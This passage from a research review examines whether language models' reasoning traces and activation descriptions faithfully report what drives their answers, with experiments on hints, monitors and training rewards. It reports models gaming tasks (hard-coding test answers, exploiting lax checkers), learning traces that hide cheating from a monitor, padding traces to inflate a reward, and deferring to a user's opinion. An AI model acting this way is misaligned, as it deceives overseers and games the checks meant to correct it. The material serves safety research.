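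They then showed Claude Opus 4.8 the original transcripts and asked it to predict whether particular edits would change the behaviour. Giving it an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder didn't improve its predictions. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but for edits that did change the behaviour, they explicitly identified one as the cause of the other only 0.6% of the time.

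In Denamganaï's hint test, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B answered multiple-choice questions without writing any reasoning, and a linear probe could detect from the activations whether a hint had caused the answer. The verbaliser's descriptions of those activations never mentioned the hint. For Qwen, no judge that relied on the descriptions closed more than 8% of the gap between its baseline and a perfect score. The verbaliser largely lost the information when it put the activations into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, by jaisood, reports a milder failure, in which descriptions can mention an influence but don't indicate whether it changed the outcome.

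In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) ran their own hint test on Qwen3-8B. Scores on the test stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 rounds of training, even though reconstruction kept getting better. The descriptions also became less likely to mention a plausible method for solving a maths problem as training went on. The reconstruction score can therefore rise while the descriptions lose information that an assessor wants.

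Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint, but Denamganaï's probe results suggest that they contain some, at least in other models. When Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbaliser activations from 28 layers and a weighted mix from earlier tokens, it did better on most tests but not on the hint test. Describing one moment in a computation may not be enough to identify a cause, since a faithful report also has to describe how several states combined.

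### Checking where the words come from

An activation reader can invent details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their autoencoders made false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. That may not hold for other models, since *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that unsupported details increased with training in Qwen, Gemma and Apertus. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more often true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) changed individual claims to test whether the reconstruction depended on them, and could detect such dependence for only about 2% of the prominent specific claims.

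When Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true statements throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. Rewarding true statements only briefly at the end of training made the claims more accurate without this problem. But the judge could check only claims about the text, not claims about the model's reasoning.

A reader can also be right without learning anything about the model's reasoning, because it may recover the prompt from the activation and work out an answer itself. This problem is known as text inversion. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) argues that a system with no access to the model's internals can pass some of the usual tests. The assessor should therefore give the same text and questions to a model without the activations. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* made this comparison for predicting tokens in a reasoning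 trace. The oracle scored 0.38 on the next tokens and 0.45 on the previous ones, while a model that saw only the text scored 0.30 and 0.20. The activations seem to have added something, but the oracle answered questions more readily when it received no activations, so a confident answer doesn't show that it read them.

The strength of the comparison model matters too. Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B guessed an essay writer's native language better from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better still from the essay alone, so the clues were in the text. The verbaliser may have done some of the inferring, rather than only revealing knowledge hidden in Qwen3-8B.

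Shuffling the activations is another useful control. Denamganaï wrote a true account of each conversation and made false versions by altering one or two claims. A judge with the description of Qwen's activation ranked the true account above a false one 61.5% of the time. With a description from a different conversation, the figure was still 56.3%, because the wording of the accounts gave some of them away. The right description closed only a small part of the remaining gap:

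$$\frac{0.615 - 0.563}{1 - 0.563} \approx 12\%$$

The figure was about 25% for Gemma and over 90% for a judge that read the conversation. Yet the descriptions were good at showing which conversation an account came from. The right account beat one from another conversation 86% of the time. Someone who saw only that result would trust the details far too much.

The verbaliser and reconstructor could also share a private code, in which punctuation or word order carries information that people don't notice. If so, rewording a description or translating it into French should ruin the reconstruction, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found only small losses. Denamganaï instead replaced the reconstructor with one from a different autoencoder. For Qwen's descriptions, the replacement distinguished true from false about as well as the original did. For Gemma's, the original did better by 12 percentage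 points, which suggests some private conventions, though the replacement did better when Denamganaï paraphrased the true descriptions.

Finally, the assessor can alter the activation and check whether the description changes to match. The second model may miss a change because it reads activations from the wrong layer. Bazzani and Mossing planted concepts at layer 12, and a verbaliser trained on layer 24 named them more reliably from activations at layer 12 or 18 than at layer 24. A description that doesn't mention a state is therefore weak evidence that the state is absent.

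The Dallas question would make a good test of this kind. The assessor replaces the representation of Texas with that of California, without changing the prompt, and gives the altered activation to the reader. The reader would write California if it describes the altered state, but Texas if it recovers "Dallas" and reasons from there. If the reader writes California and the model answers "Sacramento", the reader has described a state that affected the model's answer.

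## Training and designing systems to report more accurately

An activation reader doesn't change the model's own reports. Developers can try to improve those reports by training the model to write more accurate ones or by designing the system so that its reasoning is easier to follow. In training, the reward can only measure a proxy for faithfulness, so a model may learn to satisfy that proxy on the training questions and report no more faithfully on others.

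### Rewarding traces that help a reader predict

If a model writes in its reasoning trace that it used a planted hint, such as a professor's opinion, to reach its answer, a reader can predict that the model would answer differently without the hint. Hase and Potts (2026) based a training reward on this kind of prediction in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*.

They add a cue to a question and have the model answer it with and without the cue. A second model, the simulator, reads the version with the cue, the trace and the answer, and predicts the answer to the other version. If the prediction is right, the trace counts as faithful. If it is wrong, the model under training rewrites its trace to state the cue's influence, with up to ten attempts to make the simulator predict correctly. Training then makes good traces more likely and bad ones less likely by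 reducing

$$L = -R \log p(r^+, y^+ \mid x) - \lambda R \log\big(1 - p(r^-, y^- \mid x)\big)$$

where *x* is the question, *r*⁺ and *r*⁻ are the good and bad traces, and *y*⁺ and *y*⁻ are the answers that follow them. *R* weights each example by whether the trace helped or misled the simulator, compared with seeing the answer alone, and λ is 0.4.

The reward penalises traces that report an influence the cue didn't have, but it doesn't discourage the model from deferring to professors. The score is the geometric mean of the simulator's accuracy on influenced answers and its accuracy on uninfluenced answers, so a simulator that labels every answer as influenced scores zero, as does one that labels none as influenced.

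Training raised this score for the open model gpt-oss-120b by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. On one set, about logical entailment, the simulator identified 12% of the influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. Accuracy usually changed by only one or two points. Prompting models to reason faithfully worked much less well. For Qwen3-235B, the best of four prompts scored 25 points lower than training.

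The skill carried over to new cues of a similar kind. Hase and Potts trained with six cues and tested with six others, and Qwen3-235B's score on the new ones rose from 35% to 70%. For cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect, the score rose only from 53% to 57%. They also trained models on more general changes to a question, such as replacing "most" with "least", but this improved the simulator's predictions by only about two points. On two of the four sets, the gain came from more consistent answers, not better traces. They saw no transfer between the two kinds of training. The models had learned to disclose cues that recommend an answer, which is useful but much narrower than learning to explain their reasoning in general.

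In one of Hase and Potts's examples, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a spouse's last donut and adds that they think it wasn't. After training, the model wrote that it would normally judge the act unacceptable but would adjust its response to match the user's view. Hase and Potts say the trace from before training didn't mention the user's opinion, but the trace they print mentions it without admitting that the model was following it. The new admission is an improvement, but it gives the simulator everything it needs to predict the model's answer, so the reward doesn't depend on whether the model describes the rest of its reasoning correctly.

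### Rewarding traces that carry information about the output

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, reward a trace for making the model's own output more predictable. Their target is the mutual information between trace and output, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other once the question is known. They sample 16 traces for each question and estimate the information in trace *i* as

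$$\hat{I}_i = \log \pi(o_i \mid z_i, x) - \log \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} \pi(o_i \mid z_k, x)$$

where *x* is the question, *z* a trace, *o* an output and π the probability that the model assigns to the output. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.05 after each of the other 15. The average over all 16 is about 0.097, so the estimate is log(0.8/0.097), or about 2.1. If the output were equally likely after every trace, the estimate would be zero. A model that always answers 30 cm to the triangle question therefore earns nothing, however accurate its working. The researchers adjust the estimate for the length of the output, cap it and add it to the reward for the task.

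This reward doesn't require anyone to label traces as faithful. But a trace can be informative about the output without revealing what an assessor wants to know. For example, a trace for a computer program might make the program's variable names predictable but give no sign that the program cheats on its tests. Anwar and colleagues prove that a trace must contain some information about the output to help a monitor, but that containing such information doesn't guarantee it will help.

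They trained models with about 7 billion parameters on three tasks with loopholes. In a coding task, a program could pass by hard-coding the answers to two visible tests. In a mathematics task, the checker accepted any negative number as correct. In the third task, the models translated theorems into the proof-checking language Lean, but the reward checked only the syntax, so a meaningless statement could pass. Another model read the traces for signs of cheating.

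When the models were rewarded only for the task, their traces on the mathematics and Lean tasks became misleading, with what looked like genuine reasoning followed by an output that exploited the loophole. Rewarding traces in which the monitor detected no cheating made the monitor less accurate on all three tasks. On the coding task, cheating declined for about 400 training steps, then returned once the model had learned to write traces in which the monitor missed the cheating. Rewarding traces for looking acceptable can make them less informative, and *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that training only the outputs to look safe can have the same effect.

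When the researchers added the information reward, the monitor stayed accurate, though less clearly so on the Lean task. The models stopped cheating on the coding task, never started cheating on the mathematics task, and cheated less on the Lean task. The researchers also had GPT-5.4-mini rate how completely each trace accounted for its answer, from 0 to 4.

| Reward | Coding | Mathematics | Lean |
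|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

The mathematics column shows that such ratings can be unreliable. Traces trained to satisfy the monitor scored 3.27, almost as high as those trained with the information reward, although they misled the monitor more than the traces in the first row. The rating must partly reflect how complete a trace looks. The monitor's accuracy is better evidence, because the researchers could check whether each output really involved cheating. These experiments show that the reward can protect traces from becoming misleading during training, which is easier than repairing a model whose traces are already misleading. The researchers trained and tested each model on the same kind of task, so the experiments provide little evidence about transfer to other kinds.

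A model could increase the reward by writing its answer in the trace several times. Anwar and colleagues did not find this in the main experiments and suggest that the models may have had too little information about their situation to try it. They then trained GPT-OSS-120B on science questions and told it how the reward worked.

| What the prompt revealed | Traces with the answer at least twice | Information estimate |
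|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8% | 0.0509 |
| Predictable answers earn more | 55.1% | 0.0642 |
| The formula and how to exploit it | 26.0% | 0.0578 |

A judge found explicit attempts to exploit the reward in only about 1% of traces, and the researchers conclude that these attempts made no meaningful difference. But the information estimate was 26% higher in the condition with the most copying, and a judge looking only for stated intentions would miss a model that copied its answer without comment. It is also unclear how much the information reward reduces accuracy. With the ordinary prompt, it led to 81.6% accuracy, compared with 91.4% for the task reward alone, but accuracy was at least 90% with both of the other prompts.

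### What ordinary reinforcement learning does to traces

Developers already train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and is rewarded for the successful ones. This might improve reasoning traces without any special reward. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* argues that such training in effect searches for the traces most useful for reaching a high-reward answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues found that faithfulness improved early in training and then levelled off.

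Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested how much this depends on the training data. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. Their score is again based on how well a monitor detects the influence of hints, but they multiply the two rates without taking the square root.

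| Training data | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| All four | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The early figures somewhat overstate the gains because they compare the starting model with its best result in the first 300 steps, and random variation alone would make that difference positive. Even so, the early gains and later stagnation match the earlier finding. However, science training made Qwen3-4B's traces slightly less revealing on science questions and much less revealing on code. The smaller model averaged 0.21 after training on hard mathematics problems and 0.39 after training on easy ones.

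Instruction-following data helped even when it came after general training. Qwen3-4B's best score was 0.542 after general training without this data, and a further round of training on instructions alone raised it to 0.639. Better reasoning didn't reliably produce better traces, so a developer can't assume that a more capable version of a model is also easier to monitor.

Xiong and colleagues also found that hint scores rose when the models attended more to the question while generating the trace and the answer. Scores tended to fall when the models attended more to the trace while generating the answer. A model could therefore do better on hint tests by following the prompt closely, without relying more on its written reasoning. However, attention is only weak evidence of what causes an answer. The researchers also altered the end of the trace and checked whether the answer changed. Qwen3-4B's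 results on this test mostly rose and fell with its hint scores, but the smaller model's results were less consistent.

The decline that Anwar and colleagues saw with a task reward alone is compatible with these gains. Their tasks rewarded cheating, so the highest-scoring solution was one that the trace didn't need to explain. Xiong and colleagues rewarded correct answers, and a trace that helps a system reach a correct answer is more likely to be informative too.

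### Training models to describe themselves

A reasoning trace can improve because the model has learned to mention certain cues. Training a model to answer questions about itself aims at a more general ability. Correct answers to train on are hard to find, but researchers have obtained them in three ways.

One way to check a model's report of its reasoning is to create the cause that it should report. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, introduced the task that Atkinson and colleagues later used, in which a model learns to choose for fictional buyers and then states the random weights behind the choices. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 100 such buyers, then used 5,000 new choices to estimate the weights that each model had learned. The models stated the weights in separate conversations, so they couldn't infer them from their own choices.

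They next trained the models to state the correct weights for half of the buyers and tested them on the other half. Finally, they tested the models on 100 new buyers about whom the models had learned nothing, so the choices reflected whatever the models already assumed. The table gives the correlation between the stated weights and those behind the choices.

| Model and preferences | Before training to report | After |
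|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, trained preferences | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini, trained preferences | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o, existing preferences | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini, existing preferences | 0.40 | 0.70 |

When asked about the trained preferences, the original models did little better than chance, so common sense can't explain the results in the first two rows. The gains for existing preferences are the most encouraging evidence of transfer in this research but harder to interpret. A model's choice of cereal for Jean Valjean and its account of that choice could both come from the same general beliefs about people. The training may also have taught the models how to use the scale, for example that weights can be negative. Having a second model guess the first model's weights would help show whether the gains come from these sources or from the first model's knowledge of its own choices.

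Even a correlation of 0.74 leaves almost half of the variation in the weights unexplained. Plunkett and colleagues also tested only choices between options with several attributes, so their results don't show that a model could describe a chain of dependent steps.

Interpretability research is a second source of correct answers. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on a model and trained a copy of it to predict the results. In one experiment, they added a line such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions, and the copy had to predict whether removing the hint would change the model's answer, and to what. In another, they replaced some of the model's activations with those from a different prompt.

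| Model explaining Qwen3-8B | Effect of removing a hint | Effect of replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 8.9% | 5.0% |

The figures are the share of predictions that were entirely correct. Qwen's lead over Llama suggests that a model has an advantage in explaining itself. A third task was to describe what activates a feature of Llama-3.1-8B. Two closely related models did about as well as a copy of Llama-3.1-8B, and a Llama model almost nine times as large did slightly worse. The advantage may therefore come from having similar activations, which is close to Song and colleagues' objection about nearly identical models.

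The skill of describing isolated features transferred to whole activations and, less accurately, to the difference between two activations. But Li and colleagues trained for each type of question, so they didn't show that learning to predict the effect of a hint helps a model explain anything else. They also left the original model unchanged and trained a copy to explain it. Training may have altered the copy's computation, but its explanations still describe the original's, so the copy is closer to an activation reader than to a model reporting its own reasoning.

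The third way is to disturb a model's internal state and train the model to locate the disturbance. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, injected a concept into one of ten sentences and trained Llama models to identify the sentence. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, improved from 9.6% to 60.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. To test whether the training transferred to a different task, they injected a concept into two sentences and asked which injection was stronger.

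Hahami and colleagues report that accuracy on this second task rose from 30.2% to 52.2% and call this generalisation, but guessing would give 50%. The 52.2% came from a version of the training that included naming the concept, while the version that located sentences best scored 47.8%. These are averages over many layers and strengths. At the best setting both versions were right every time, so the training did transfer to some extent under favourable conditions. Training also lowered accuracy on a standard test of knowledge, which the paper plays down. The drop was 1 to 2 points in the best-performing versions of an 8-billion-parameter model, but almost 8 points in another. The paper leaves open whether the skill extends to ordinary reasoning.

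Singh and colleagues cite a 32-billion-parameter model that, after similar training, detected 95.5% of injected concepts with no false alarms. They warn that such training may create a mechanism specific to the task rather than reveal a general ability. The results on comparing strengths are consistent with that warning.

### Designing the system so that there is less to leave out

Designers can also restrict what each step of the reasoning can access, as they do when they hand a problem to a solver. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had an early Claude model divide a question into sub-questions, answer each one in a fresh conversation and then combine the answers. For the triangle, a sub-question might ask for the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, and the conversation that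 answers it wouldn't contain the false total of 32 cm.

They compared this with an ordinary trace and with one that used sub-questions within a single conversation. The second and third rows of the table show how strongly the final answer depended on the written steps.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | Sub-questions, one conversation | Sub-questions, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
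| Sensitivity to cutting steps | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Sensitivity to planted mistakes | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Accuracy lost to a biased prompt, in points | 11.3 | 16.0 | 3.6 |

The question-and-answer format alone made the model more sensitive to planted mistakes but did not reduce its susceptibility to bias. Using separate conversations reduced the effect of a biased prompt but lowered accuracy by about four points. As with the neural module networks, limiting the information available to each part helped make the report more faithful.

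The protection is only partial. The model sees the whole question when it writes the sub-questions, so it can carry a bias into their wording, and it sees the question again when it combines the answers. Relying more on the written steps also makes a mistake in one sub-answer more likely to reach the final answer.

A more radical design simplifies the network itself. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero, leaving as few as about one in a thousand, so that each neuron connected to only a few others. For simple tasks, the circuits in these networks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well.

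One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The researchers found the entire circuit, which has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects the opening mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and the second's to copy its type. Another circuit, for nested lists, averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this signal and cause the network to close too few brackets. The network made this mistake, as did ordinary networks of similar ability.

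Weight-sparse transformers could let an assessor compare a report with a complete circuit instead of a partial graph, though the networks don't describe their own reasoning. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many of the nonzero weights in these networks have individual roles that people can understand.

Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse networks will probably never match the most capable models. They suggest instead training a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with translators between the two networks' activations. In a first test, changing the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark also changed what the ordinary network wrote. For now, this approach can explain a few narrow behaviours of a larger model but can't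 replace that model.

### What to test again after training

Training a model on reports can also change its answers. An assessor should therefore first remeasure the model's accuracy and how often it follows cues, since a model could disclose every cue it follows and still follow more of them than before.

The hint test should then use cues that the training left out, such as warnings against an answer, correct hints and information from tools. It should also include questions with no cue, or with a cue that doesn't affect the answer, to check whether the model falsely reports using one. The judge shouldn't be the model that supplied the reward, because the trained model may have learned what satisfies that judge. If the training rewarded informative traces, the assessor can delete every statement of the answer from a trace and check whether the remaining reasoning predicts the output.

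A model that acknowledges more cues doesn't necessarily rely more on its written reasoning, so the assessor should also repeat the test of planting mistakes in that reasoning. If the system answers sub-questions separately, the assessor can plant a hint in the original question to check whether the wording of the sub-questions passes it on.

Some faults won't appear in any of these tests. Barez and colleagues note that when a model uses an undisclosed shortcut, its trace can be coherent throughout, and only a test of the model's internals will reveal the shortcut. Probes and activation readers made for the earlier version may no longer work on the retrained model, so the assessor should first confirm that they can detect a known, planted state. If a trained copy writes the explanations, the assessor has to check them against the model that people use, and repeat the check whenever a developer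 updates that model.
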